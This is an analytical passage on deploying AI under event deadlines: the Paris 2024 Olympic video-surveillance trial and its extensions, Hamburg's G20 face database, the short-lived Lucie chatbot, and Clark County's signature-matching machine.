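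## AI video surveillance at the Paris 2024 Olympics

At the 2024 Olympics, France used algorithmic video surveillance, software that looks for events rather than particular people. Parliament attached more conditions to it than the police in Tampa or Cardiff had faced, including an expiry date. After the Games, France published an official evaluation with counts of how often some of the cameras were right. The software was fairly good at spotting people in places where nobody should be, poor at spotting abandoned bags and close to useless at detecting fires. Lawmakers have since renewed the permission twice, and it now runs to the end of 2030.

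### What Article 10 allowed

French security services have far more camera images than people to watch them. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to the evaluation committee's report on the trial, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The Games were expected to bring 13 million spectators to about fifty venues. If software could pick out the few cameras worth looking at, the same staff could cover many more cameras.

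Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 allowed the police, the fire services and the security staff of SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP to try AI video surveillance software. They could use it only at sporting, recreational or cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and on the public transport serving those events. A decree then listed eight things they could use the software to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusions into closed areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding and fires.

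The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification, and linking the software to other databases of personal information. The software could analyse only live images, so the police could not use it to search recordings for a suspect. It was allowed only to raise alerts, and no decision about a person could rest on an alert alone. Operators saw which camera had triggered an alert, when, and for what kind of event, but had to find the cause in the image themselves. RATP would have liked the software to mark the spot on the screen, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the image without a hint, which gives some protection against their tendency to agree with the software.

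A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, and the authorisation expired after at most a month unless renewed. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, approved Article 10 on 17 May 2023 because of limits like these. It also ruled that a prefect must end an authorisation immediately when the reasons for it disappear, although the law said only that the prefect "may" do so.

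The whole permission expired on 31 March 2025, and the government had to give parliament an evaluation three months earlier. The evaluation committee had an independent chair, Christian Vigouroux, and included members of parliament, the police and the transport companies, along with specialists in technology, data protection and civil liberties. The police and the transport companies supplied most of the figures and approved the technical findings, so the poor results did not come from hostile outsiders.

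### Software that cities had already bought

Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had acquired similar software before the law existed. SNCF and RATP had joined Prevent, a European programme with a budget of 13.3 million euros, to develop tools that find an abandoned bag and then look for its owner by clothing and build.

The legal basis for AI video surveillance was doubtful. In July 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, concluded that police needed a specific law to use it, and that a series of local initiatives could not replace a national debate. Campaigners had taken several cities to court, but judges mostly dismissed the cases without ruling on whether the surveillance was legal.

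Demand for AI video surveillance predated the Games. Government departments had been discussing the technology with the security industry since 2020, and officials drafted a clause for an earlier security bill in 2021. After security failures at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022, the government's delegate for major sporting events and two Senate committees recommended a law. This sequence is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window. The Comité d'évaluation also records that one aim was to encourage the French security industry. A state plan for the legacy of the Games also covered the 2023 Rugby World Cup and later events "in France or abroad".

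Yet Article 10 also stopped some projects. SNCF and RATP cancelled the Prevent tests planned for 2024 because the new law did not allow searching by clothing and because they could now test only products from the national contract. In June 2024, a judge at the Council of State, the highest administrative court, declined to suspend CNIL's finding against Veesion, a company whose software looks for the gestures of shoplifters.

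Parliament's exception for the Olympics was stricter than the unofficial practice before it, but it is less clear how far the exception replaced that practice. The Loire-Atlantique department equipped the Saint-Nazaire bridge with similar software in June 2023 and went to court when the prefecture objected. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), opponents in the lower house of parliament complained that cities were still using such tools illegally.

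### Fourteen months from law to opening ceremony

Paris won the Games in September 2017, but the government did not present its bill until 22 December 2022, and then asked parliament to hurry. Time was short by 2023, mostly because of the government's own delay. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank on digital policy, asked how to explain such a lack of foresight when everyone had known the date for five years.

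The decrees and procurement took more time. The decree setting out the eight uses appeared on 28 August 2023, and the decree on evaluation followed on 11 October. The interior ministry opened the tender in August and chose its suppliers in December. By then the Rugby World Cup, the first event the software was supposed to help protect, had already ended.

To save time, the ministry bought finished products and signed one national contract instead of letting each operator choose. It gave up on analysing images from drones because the products were not mature enough, and it excluded software that goes on learning from the images it sees. To get some variety, the ministry divided the country into three regions and let no company be first choice in more than one. But apart from Cannes, all the users were in or around Paris. Wintics supplied the police, SNCF and RATP, Videtics supplied Cannes,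 and nobody switched on the third winner's software.

Before deployment, the national testing institute ran five of the products in a laboratory on footage that the ministry had prepared, and technical quality counted for 60 percent of the score. The software performed differently in stations and streets, where camera height, weather, light and furniture all affected what it detected. The test footage could not include every combination of these conditions.

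Operators had to calibrate each camera on site. They drew a zone on the picture, chose which events to look for there and set a threshold, such as a number of people per square metre. Drawing the zone is tricky because the image is flat. The head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the tracks, and the zone has to allow for that.

About four months remained to test and calibrate the software before the Games, and the law's safeguards, which were meant to limit surveillance, also limited this work. Operators could use the software only to protect a qualifying event, and most of those lasted two or three days. An interior ministry representative also had to supervise every calibration. Under these rules, Cannes, which tried the software at its film festival in May 2024, had four days of calibration, the last on the day before the festival opened.

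The operators had calibrated their cameras in fine weather, but the Olympics opened in heavy rain, and they had to switch some cameras off for a while. Both suppliers learned of weaknesses from the early tests and improved their software, but only some of the improvements reached the system in time.

The evaluators also started late, in February 2024, two months after the ministry had chosen the suppliers, so they had no say in the technical requirements. The government formally appointed them in June, and they finalised their evaluation protocol on 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony.

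### Results for the eight uses

By the end of 2024, the four users had tried the software at about thirty events and seventy places, using about 800 cameras. This cost about 0.9 million euros, a tiny fraction of what the Athens network cost. The table gives the evaluators' judgement of each use and the main figures behind it.

| Use | Judgement | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a closed area | Broadly satisfactory | RATP during the Olympics: 1,222 true and 324 false alerts |
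| Going the wrong way | Broadly satisfactory | Few false alerts; one step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert |
| Overcrowding | Broadly satisfactory | SNCF during the Olympics: no false alerts, but only a handful of true ones |
| Crowd surges | Uncertain | SNCF: 2 detections; RATP during the Olympics: none |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | RATP during the Olympics: 42 true and 151 false alerts, 2 of them useful; SNCF: 102 true and 168 false, 21 of them useful |
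| Weapons | Uneven | Tested only in Cannes; many false alerts, some improvement by December |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | Alerts for car headlights, flashing police lights and shop signs |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police dropped it before live use |

Among the uses with substantial figures, intrusion detection performed best, with about 79 percent of RATP's alerts correct. The task is relatively simple because almost nobody has a reason to be in a railway tunnel, so the rare-target problem that spoiled the Cardiff results hardly arises. A correct alert is not always useful, though, because maintenance workers authorised to be on the tracks also trigger alerts. RATP never issued a formal report of an offence after an alert. SNCF issued one, to a person in a closed tunnel, and an alert also led to the arrest of someone on the tracks at the Gare du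 Nord.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. At RATP, 78 percent of the alerts were wrong, and only 2 of 193 were useful to staff. At SNCF, 168 of 270 alerts were false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and things like puddles, reflections and patches of light caused 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment that was unattended but not a concern, so only 21 alerts, or about 8 percent of the total, were useful. More seriously, the software sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

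Some of these errors follow directly from the ban on identifying people. If a traveller leaves a suitcase and a stranger stands beside it, software that can't tell the two people apart will treat the suitcase as attended. Tracking the owner would probably reduce these errors, but it would also be much more intrusive, and Parliament chose to accept the errors instead.

Whether a high share of false alerts matters depends on how many there are. SNCF needed no extra staff to handle its own. In Cannes, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms during the thirteen-day festival. Only one municipal police officer was on duty per shift, and alarms arrived at a rate of about two a minute, day and night. No officer can examine that many alarms properly, and none of them led to an intervention on the ground.

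People stretching out an arm or scratching their nose triggered many of the false gun alerts in Cannes. The software also missed some real guns that police officers wore close to the body. By the time of the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol and a toy gun won at a fairground stall, but false alerts were still common. At least one supplier, Wintics, was more cautious than the decree required. It had decided not to offer gun detection because its product was not good enough at it.

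The software that the Paris police tested could not reliably tell a person on the ground from an object of about the same size. The police discovered this during calibration and left fall detection off. Even a hurried calibration can therefore be worthwhile if the people running it are free to drop a function that fails.

The detections led to very few interventions. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, a report for the Senate's law committee, counted eight on the ground, seven by SNCF and one by the Paris police. That works out to more than 100,000 euros per intervention. The two senators reasonably argued that interventions are not the only measure of success, because an operator also learns something by checking a screen and ruling out a danger. But this argument holds only if the alerts are good, and they considered the quality still uneven.

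### What the cameras missed

The evaluation contains far less about the events the software failed to detect. False alerts are easy to count because an operator looks at every alert. To count missed events, people have to watch the same cameras and record everything that happens, which the users rarely did.

SNCF reviewed the incidents that staff had reported to its control centre and found none that the software should have caught. This is mildly reassuring, although staff may not have noticed or reported every incident. The review also showed that when crowding caused trouble at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set to detect it had a view of the crowd, so even perfect software would have missed it.

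The Paris police did not systematically check the software's accuracy. During the Paralympics, it detected two police patrols in a closed area at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue. Visiting members of the Comité d'évaluation asked whether other patrols had passed through undetected, which nobody had checked. The police did so at the committee's request and found that there had been only two patrols that day, so the software had detected both. This was useful evidence, and getting it seems to have taken little more than a few questions.

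The committee had wanted more staged tests, in which staff would leave a bag on a platform, walk into a forbidden zone or simulate the start of a fire. Logan Airport's trial with volunteers had worked in much the same way. The French users said they lacked the time and staff. The committee accepted this for crowd surges, which are difficult to stage, but was less convinced about the other uses.

Without these tests, it is hard to know what an absence of alerts means. RATP set the threshold for crowd surges so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics. Several users also set a high threshold for overcrowding to avoid overburdening their operators, and the software produced no overcrowding alerts at the Cannes festival. There may have been nothing to detect, but it is equally possible that the software would have missed a real emergency. SNCF's perfect score for overcrowding is therefore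 much less impressive than it looks.

### More police, less need for software

Parliament had justified the trial by the exceptional dangers of the Olympics, but the Comité d'évaluation found that the software was less useful during the Games than at ordinary concerts and matches. It called this an apparent paradox. The software was less useful because France had filled Paris with police officers, soldiers, private guards and volunteers, and someone on the spot would usually notice a problem before an operator had finished checking an alert.

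The authorities also chose not to depend on the software. Those who most wanted to reduce the risks relied on people first, because an experiment might fail. At most of the Olympic sites, the Paris police connected fewer than ten cameras and tested one to three uses. They trained fewer than ten operators before the Olympics and about twenty more for the Paralympics. The committee attributed this caution partly to a lack of resources and experience, which was partly due to the late start.

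If the software had failed completely in Paris, the security plan would have changed very little. That made this a sensible way to handle an immature tool under a deadline, since the usual worry about premature deployment is that people will trust an unreliable system. But it also weakens the case for rushing the software into use. If the Games could manage without it, the government could have waited a year and tested it at football matches.

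At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police pointed cameras at the far bank of the river, which was closed to the public, and found them more useful than elsewhere. But branches moving in the wind, animals and insects set off many false alerts.

The software worked better where operators had more time with it. In Cannes, the marathon was over too quickly for anyone to correct the settings, while the Christmas market lasted long enough for the police to recalibrate the cameras and work more closely with the supplier. The Paris police could also adapt the system at the Stade de France, where they ran repeated trials. Operators needed the same cameras in the same places for weeks, so wider deployment for a single event would not have solved the problem. Yet parliament had authorised the technology only for temporary events, and people drew very different conclusions from this result.

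### Too little time, or a pretext?

All four users wanted to make the software permanent, or at least to continue the trial. They had an interest in saying so, since they had invested staff and money in it. But they also had to deal with the false alerts, and they could have let the trial expire if the software had been only a nuisance. Their complaints about the calendar are well supported. The late decrees, the short calibration and the improvement in Cannes suggest that the 2024 results understate what the software could do.

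Rights groups opposed the trial from the start. The OLN (2023), a coalition of French digital rights organisations, called the software a technology of mass surveillance and asked the Constitutional Council to strike it out. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net described a strategy of "small steps", in which the state uses the Olympics as a pretext to introduce surveillance as an experiment and then keeps extending it.

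There is decent evidence for that view as well. The cities' purchases, the contacts with industry and the legacy plan all came before the law. The permission also lasted more than six months after the Paralympics, and officials used it for Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards in Cannes and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. La Quadrature du Net cites these events as proof that officials interpret the risk of terrorism very broadly. That criticism is a little unfair where concerts are concerned, since a bomber killed 22 people at an Ariana Grande concert in Manchester in 2017. But if every large concert qualifies, the software is no longer an exceptional measure.

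Both accounts could be true. Officials may have wanted the software for years, used the Olympics to get it and then honestly found that they had too little time to test it. If time was the only problem, the remedy is a better-designed trial, with staged tests and a count of missed events, and parliament should wait for its results before going any further. If the Games were a pretext, one would expect the software's authorised use to expand regardless of what the evaluators found.

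The Comité d'évaluation mostly sided with the government on civil liberties, concluding that the system, as it stood, did not infringe public freedoms in either its design or its use. The senators' report adds that CNIL carried out six inspections during the Games and three later, and that users had generally kept to the purposes allowed by law. In one clear breach of procedure, the Paris police published the order authorising the software for the start of the Olympics five days after switching it on, and blamed an internal error at a very busy time. They also failed to tell the evaluators in time about some of the sites, including the Palace of Versailles.

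This finding deserves some weight because the evaluators visited control rooms before, during and after the Games and were frank about the software's failures. But it applies only to a small trial without biometric identification, in which most alerts led to no action. The committee thought that the authorities had not informed the public well enough, and it received so few reactions from the public that it wondered why. It said that whether to drop the system, extend it or make it permanent was a political decision outside its remit.

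### The permission grows to 2030

In February 2025, Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded for the Senate that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial, with better training and public information and a clearer method of evaluation. They also suggested letting users choose their own products and going beyond sporting and cultural events. Their conclusion is a fair reading of the evidence, but it means that a badly run trial led to a recommendation for another, which gives people little reason to run the first one well.

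The government's supporters added an extension of the trial to a transport security bill that was already going through parliament. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council removed it in decision 2025-878 DC because it had no connection, "even indirect", with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the Council. The Council was enforcing a rule about amendments and did not decide whether the extension was justified. The trial had already expired on 31 March, and for most of a year France had no law that allowed this use of the software. The expiry date therefore worked, though perhaps only because the extension had been attached to an unrelated bill.

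The next attempt to renew the trial was Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), a note by France's Human Rights League (LDH), warned that the bill's security measures would seriously violate fundamental freedoms. The Senate adopted the final text on 5 February 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026).

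The renewal ran only to 31 December 2027, about two years before the Winter Games, which is odd but makes sense if the purpose was to finish testing first. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the deputy reviewing the bill's security measures noted that there had not been enough time in 2024, and named the AI cameras as one of the two main examples. Officials had assured her that security preparations for Paris had sped up only two years before the Games. This did not entirely satisfy her, and the Paris results suggest that she was right to have doubts. Still, the 2027 end date left almost two years for a proper trial and then a pause to consider the results.

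An earlier renewal had already extended the experiment under the 2023 law to 2027, and by July 2026 lawmakers were replacing that date with 2030. The new extension was part of RIPOST, a wide-ranging public order law unrelated to the Olympics. Socialist deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to keep the 2027 date, arguing that the results of the experiment were now known, but it failed. The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of RIPOST over the summer.

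RIPOST also lets the police use the software at buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place, under the text that both houses' negotiators agreed, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026* (2026). The interior minister draws up the list of these places. The authorisation lasts as long as the one for the cameras if the danger is permanent, or up to three months, renewable by the prefect, if it comes from exceptional circumstances.

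The main technical argument for this change comes from the evaluation, which found that the software worked best with fixed cameras and long calibration. A permanent site offers both, but the critics' main complaint is that an exception for the Olympics has become part of ordinary policing. The timing supports the critics, because less than six months passed between the final vote on the first renewal and the agreement on the second, hardly enough to run and evaluate a new trial. Lawmakers therefore widened the permission largely on the basis of the same results that had seemed too weak to justify making it permanent in February 2025.

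The Olympic law has also become a model for other uses. The Assemblée nationale passed a bill at first reading that would let shops use similar software against theft until the end of 2027, and an amendment from January 2026 explicitly copied the approach of Article 10. Supporters then tried to insert the measure into the RIPOST bill, but the joint committee of the two houses refused. La Quadrature du Net says many shops use such software anyway, although CNIL considers it illegal.

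In September 2026 the minister's list of permanent sites was still unknown. La Quadrature du Net was also asking which companies would supply the software, and whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee.

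## Two summits: Hamburg in 2017 and Paris in 2025

A summit can push AI into use early, either because it creates an emergency for the host city's police or because it gives the host government a showcase. Hamburg's police built a searchable database of faces after riots at the 2017 G20 meeting, but they started work on it months after the meeting ended. In January 2025, eighteen days before an AI summit in Paris, a French company opened a chatbot to the public and closed it within days, but nobody has shown that the summit determined the launch date. The deadline therefore explains less in these cases than it did at the Olympics.

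### The G20 face database

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Hamburg in early July 2017. Some of the protests turned into severe riots, and the police set up a special commission called "Black Block" to find the people responsible. By August 2018 the commission held about 100 terabytes of footage, and city government representatives told a parliamentary committee that just watching the video would have taken more than 60 years. These figures appear in HmbBfDI's *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (2018), the order by which the city's data protection commissioner later tried to have the database deleted.

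The footage came from the police themselves, the internet, the media, cameras at eight suburban railway stations, and members of the public, who could upload files to a federal police website for ten days from 8 July. The police threw out more than 4,500 of the 14,334 files people sent in because they had nothing to do with the G20. Some of these were pornographic. A file could stay in the collection if it came from roughly the right place and time, even if it didn't show a crime. The commission loaded the station footage without looking through it first.

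On 23 November 2017 the police began feeding about 17 terabytes of footage into a program called Videmo 360, which took eight weeks to process it. The program looked for faces, turned each one it found into a numerical template like those the Cardiff police used, and stored the template with the file name and time. The police left out more than 80 terabytes from underground stations, partly because copying and analysing them would have taken too long. By the following August the database drew on 31,637 files, about half of them videos. There was no figure for how many people it contained.

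Searches began on 1 March 2018. An officer who saw signs of a crime in a clip first asked the prosecutors for permission to search for the person. Officers then grouped the face from the clip with any other pictures they had of the suspect, such as a police photograph from the summit, and the program compared the group with the whole database in about ten minutes. Staff removed the wrong matches, added the right ones to the group and searched again until they found nothing new. They sometimes collected more than 2,000 images of one person. A mistake can spread, because once an officer adds a stranger's face to the group, the next search will look for the stranger too.

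By November 2018 the software had helped the police identify four people. They had run 690 searches by the time of the deletion order a month later, and 782 by September 2019, according to *Face recognition after G20* (2019). The four identifications are only a partial measure of the software's usefulness, because the police also wanted to trace what suspects did before and after an offence, and more than once they found that a suspect had taken part in further crimes. The head of the special commission spoke of a "completely new standard" of evidence. Checking that claim would require knowing how many wrong faces the program offered and how many right ones it missed, but the judges who later reviewed the database examined neither.

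### The deletion order and the court

The police told the commissioner, Johannes Caspar, about their plan and met his office in October 2017, before they had loaded any data. In July 2018, after they had been searching the database for four months, he told them in writing for the first time that it was unlawful. The police, the prosecutors and the city's interior minister disagreed. On 18 December 2018 he ordered the police to delete the face templates but let them keep the footage. In *Mündliche Verhandlung zum Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssoftware*, a statement on the day of the court hearing, he pointed out that before the G20 they had managed to search for suspects without automatic face recognition.

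Caspar's main objection was that no law specifically allowed the police to measure the faces of thousands of people they did not suspect of anything and keep the results for months. The database could include peaceful demonstrators and people who had only caught a suburban train between 6 and 10 July, and nobody informed them. He also worried that the police could use the templates to reconstruct people's movements, contacts and attendance at protests, which might discourage people from protesting.

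The police answered that the program was only an aid for viewing footage they had obtained lawfully. They also argued that it could not identify anyone because they had not linked it to other databases. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the four names. Officers had filmed people's identity papers during checks, so the footage itself contained some of the information needed to identify people.

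The city sued on 15 January 2019, and the police searched 92 more times between the order and September. Before the verdict, the state government also moved to take away the commissioner's strongest power. The city's administrative court annulled the order on 23 October 2019 (Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg, *17 K 203/19*, 2019).

The judges held that Caspar could act only against what the police were doing with the data, but had based his order on what they might do. Germany's federal data protection act allows the police to process biometric data when this is "strictly necessary" for their work, and the court thought the processing met that test because viewing the footage by hand would have taken years. It also doubted that a commissioner could in effect suspend an act of parliament because he found it too vague.

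The court reasonably asked for evidence of actual misuse, but other parts of its reasoning are less convincing. It suggested that people were in the database because they had been near serious crimes, often by choice, which may be true of marchers but is hardly true of commuters. It also said that searches suppressed innocent people's data and showed only suspects. But the program listed similar faces and left officers to remove the wrong ones, so officers did see some innocent people. The judges had little precedent to guide them. Engel, in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, found the German word for facial recognition in only 53 of 1.6 million court decisions.

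The court's list of milder steps Caspar could have taken is more useful for other cases. He could have made the police log every access, keep the database separate from others and prove that they had deleted it by a certain time. He could also have demanded a set-up order, the formal document that German criminal procedure requires for such a database. The court had asked to see one and learned that the police had never written it. The police said a system description with much the same content had been enough, and Caspar had never complained. But a description by Polizei Hamburg, the city's police force, set no time limit for deleting the data and left the decision to the prosecutors. The responsible prosecutor had limited the searches to medium and serious crimes, but only orally.

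Lack of time can't explain these gaps. Almost eight months passed between the summit and the first search, far longer than needed to write rules on who may use a database and when to erase it. The riots made the investigation urgent and gave the police an unusual amount of footage, but they did not create a deadline for deploying the software. If Caspar had asked for the court's conditions at the meeting in October 2017, he might have got most of them.

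Caspar's side took the case to the higher administrative court. The police eventually deleted the database themselves because they no longer needed it, according to Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20*. Caspar welcomed this, but noted that the 2019 ruling allowed the police to build such a database again and that they were considering doing so for other major events. In August 2018 the city government had already said that the system would remain available to the state's criminal police for that purpose.

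### Lucie's two days online

Paris hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French Foreign Ministry promised in a notice on 22 January, *AI Action Summit* (2025), that the city would become the AI capital of the world for the occasion. The next day, the software company Linagora opened a chatbot called Lucie to the public.

Lucie is a small, open language model with about 7 billion parameters, built by a French group that includes public research institutes. Its makers wanted to reduce the dominance of English, so they trained it on equal amounts of French and English text. They did most of the training between September and December 2024, only weeks before the public could use the model.

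Lucie's developers knew that it was not ready to be a general assistant. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had never set out to build an assistant in the style of ChatGPT. The model had not gone through alignment training, in which developers use people's judgements of good and bad answers to correct a model's behaviour, because the team lacked the resources to collect the data. On a standard test of school mathematics, the underlying model got 8.4 percent of the answers right after the main phase of training and 23.5 percent after an extra phase with more mathematical text. The team released two versions that could follow instructions, but called them demonstrations.

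Le Bonbon's *Lucie is a French woman firmly in a temporary* (2025) reports that the website was meant to stay open for a month. Users soon found that Lucie answered 17 to 5 × (3 + 2), the result of ignoring the brackets. Guy's *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* (2025) reports that it also described cow's eggs as a healthy food and said the square root of a goat was one. Sugy's *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul* (2025) adds that it would talk like Adolf Hitler if asked. Linagora closed the site on Saturday 25 January, two days after the launch.

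The company called the release premature and said it had been "carried away by our own enthusiasm". It had known that Lucie was only partially trained to follow instructions, but had wrongly thought it could open a public site anyway, partly to collect conversations for further training. Linagora also admitted that it should have warned users about the model's limits. A notice calling Lucie a research prototype would have taken almost no effort and spared the company much of the ridicule over the arithmetic. It would not have prevented the Hitler imitations; that would have required alignment training or a filter. Linagora's director told Guy that the team would next test an improved version in private, which it could have done before opening Lucie to the public.

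Official promotion had raised expectations. An education ministry account announced that the public could now use Lucie and that a version for education should follow in 2025. The ministry was not yet a partner in the project, but readers could easily have concluded that schoolchildren would soon be using the chatbot.

### Did the summit set the launch date?

The evidence that the Paris summit sped up Lucie's release is only circumstantial. Lucie, a French model with state backing, went online less than three weeks before France hosted AI companies and heads of government. A one-month trial would have run through the summit. Lucie's developer had an obvious reason to want it online by then.

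But Linagora did not mention the summit in the explanation that the press quoted, and Guy mentions it only as background. According to a presentation by Hunter (2025), one of the model's makers, the project's public funding ran from September 2024 to August 2026, so the grant did not require a finished product by February. The training ended in December and the paper on the model is dated January, so one would expect a launch around late January even without a summit. An internal plan that tied the launch to 10 February would suggest that the summit affected the timing, as would evidence that staff had asked for a delay and managers had refused because of the summit.

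Other French projects did have the summit as their deadline. In November 2024 the government launched 35 AI "challenges", which did not include Lucie, so that it could present the results in Paris. More than 100 applications arrived in barely four working days. The French government's *France 2030* (2025), the press release announcing the results, lists at least seven challenges that were just starting or had yet to start. One of its ten main achievements, a tool for detecting deepfakes, is marked "in progress". The release also claims that a prototype for detecting oxygen shortage in newborn babies, validated on 169 brain recordings, could save a thousand lives a year in Europe. The summit clearly affected the timing of these projects and probably encouraged some of the claims. However, most of the projects were prototypes, datasets or software kits, so a weak result was less likely to hurt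 anyone.

### Why Lucie closed so much faster

Lucie was open to the public for about two days, while the Hamburg database existed for at least 23 months. Part of the reason is that Lucie's users could see its errors and post them online, and Linagora could close the site without anyone else's approval. If the summit influenced Linagora at all, it may have hastened the closure as much as the launch, since no company wants to be ridiculed nationally as summit guests arrive. Closing the site also did the company little harm, because it could keep improving the model, which it had published openly anyway.

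The Hamburg police believed, plausibly, that they would lose evidence if they deleted the templates. The commissioner had the power to order deletion, but he took more than a year from his first meeting with the police to use it, and the court then overruled him. The harm was also harder to see than in Lucie's case. Lucie's failure mainly embarrassed its makers and their public backers, whereas the Hamburg database put an unknown number of people at a small risk of becoming suspects by mistake, and took away some of their privacy either way. A passenger who had changed trains at Altona station that weekend had no reason to complain, because nobody had told them they might be in the database.

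## Signature checks, chatbots and voter rolls in American elections

The law fixes both polling day in an American election and the date by which officials must finish the count. In 2020, Nevada's largest county met these deadlines partly by letting software approve the signatures on postal ballots. In 2024, an election instead slowed the deployment of AI, as Google and other companies limited what their chatbots would say about voting. Before the 2026 midterms, states checked their voters' citizenship with a federal tool that does not use AI but was introduced in a similar hurry.

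### Clark County's signature machine

A postal voter in Nevada signs the outside of the envelope, and the ballot counts only if the signature matches the county's records. Comparing signatures by eye takes a lot of staff, and the Covid-19 pandemic greatly increased postal voting. To cope, Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and has nearly three quarters of the state's population, bought a ballot-sorting machine called Agilis and first used it in the June 2020 primary. A trial judge, James Todd Russell, later described how the machine worked in findings that the Nevada Supreme Court attached to its *Order of Affirmance* (2020).

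Agilis photographs each envelope, weighs it to check that it holds only one ballot, and reads its barcode. Software then compares the signature with one from the voter's registration file and gives it a score from 1 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the county, the ballot goes forward for counting and nobody looks at the signature. Otherwise a staff member checks it, so the software can't reject a signature itself.

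This makes the choice of threshold different from the one in Cardiff, where police had to trade false alerts against missed suspects. In Clark County, a higher threshold reduces wrongly accepted signatures but creates more work for staff.

The machine came preset to 50, and the county lowered the threshold to 40 after running its own tests. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Judge denies request to stop mail ballot counting in Clark County* (2020) reports that Adam Laxalt, a co-chair of Donald Trump's campaign in Nevada, objected that the county was matching signatures at only 40 percent when the manufacturer recommended 50. Russell found, however, that the scores are not percentages and that the manufacturer, Runbeck, recommends no particular setting and tells customers to run their own tests.

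Runbeck's Jeff Ellington testified that any setting between 15 and 85 would give much the same results. That would be true if the software gave nearly every signature either a very high or a very low score. The lower threshold would then have let through few extra ballots. Ellington had an obvious interest in making this claim, but the county could easily have checked it by counting the signatures that scored between 40 and 50.

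In the November election the software accepted roughly 30 percent of signatures and sent the rest to staff. The county received about 455,000 postal ballots, so some 136,000 signatures were accepted without anyone looking at them. The software accepted so few because many of the signatures on file were poor images from the Department of Motor Vehicles. It can't recognise a signature in an image with fewer than 200 dots per inch, so it sends the envelope to a person. The poor images therefore took up staff time, but according to Ellington they did not cause the software to accept forgeries.

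Staff then compared the two signatures on a screen. If they were unsure, a colleague looked at every signature the county had for that voter, and the hardest cases went to the registrar of voters, Joseph Gloria. A ballot could be rejected only if at least two employees agreed that the signature differed in "multiple, significant and obvious respects" from those on file. The voter could still have the ballot counted by confirming it, a procedure election officials call *curing*.

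### Kraus v. Cegavske

On 23 October 2020, eleven days before the election, the Trump campaign, the Nevada Republican Party and a voter named Fred Kraus sued Gloria and Nevada's secretary of state, Barbara Cegavske. Among other things, they asked the court to give observers better access and to stop the use of Agilis. Judge James Wilson held a one-day hearing on 28 October and ruled against them the next day. His order appears in full as an exhibit to the Democratic National Committee's *Motion to Intervene as Defendants by DNC and Nevada State Democratic Party* (2020).

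Wilson held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown the personal injury needed to bring a case. They had raised concerns about the process but offered no evidence that the county had counted an invalid vote or rejected a valid one. They had also argued that the law required a person to check each signature, because it assigned the task to the clerk "or an employee". Wilson called this argument meritless, since the law did not forbid electronic checks and expressly let counties process ballots electronically. The legislature had passed that law in August, two months after the county first used the machine.

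Timing also counted against the plaintiffs. Gloria testified that without Agilis the county would miss its 15 November deadline for completing the count, and Wilson accepted this. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had questioned Gloria about the machine in an earlier case but had not asked for an order to stop its use. If the plaintiffs had sued in the summer, the county would have had time to hire more staff, and the deadline argument would have been much weaker.

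The argument also defended the whole machine, which sorted and weighed the envelopes as well as judging signatures. The county could presumably have kept using it for sorting and had people check every signature. That would have meant about 136,000 more checks, which at a guess of thirty seconds each would take around 1,100 hours, or a week's work for 28 people. This might still have been impossible during a pandemic and an election, but Wilson's order does not consider the option.

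Eight days after the ruling, Zunino (2020), a lawyer for the state, wrote in *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino* that the testimony had shown Agilis to be "highly reliable" and that Wilson had rejected the challenge for that reason. In the order, Wilson wrote only that the plaintiffs had failed to show any error. A court can properly decide a case on that ground, because plaintiffs have to prove their claim, but the decision doesn't establish how often the machine was wrong.

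On polling day, the Nevada Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling. The plaintiffs then told the court they had settled with Gloria and Cegavske in return for a better view of some of the tables where staff handled ballots. The proposed settlement left Agilis in place, and the court dismissed the appeal on 10 November (*Kraus Vs. Cegavske*, 2020).

By then a group of voters and Republican candidates had sued in federal court. They argued that ballots with mismatched signatures were more likely to dilute votes in Clark County than elsewhere in Nevada, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stokke v. Cegavske*. Judge Andrew Gordon turned them down as well, finding "little to no evidence" that the machine was wrongly verifying signatures, according to Leonard's *Were signature verification machines in Clark County, Nevada unable to accurately confirm*.

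### Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances

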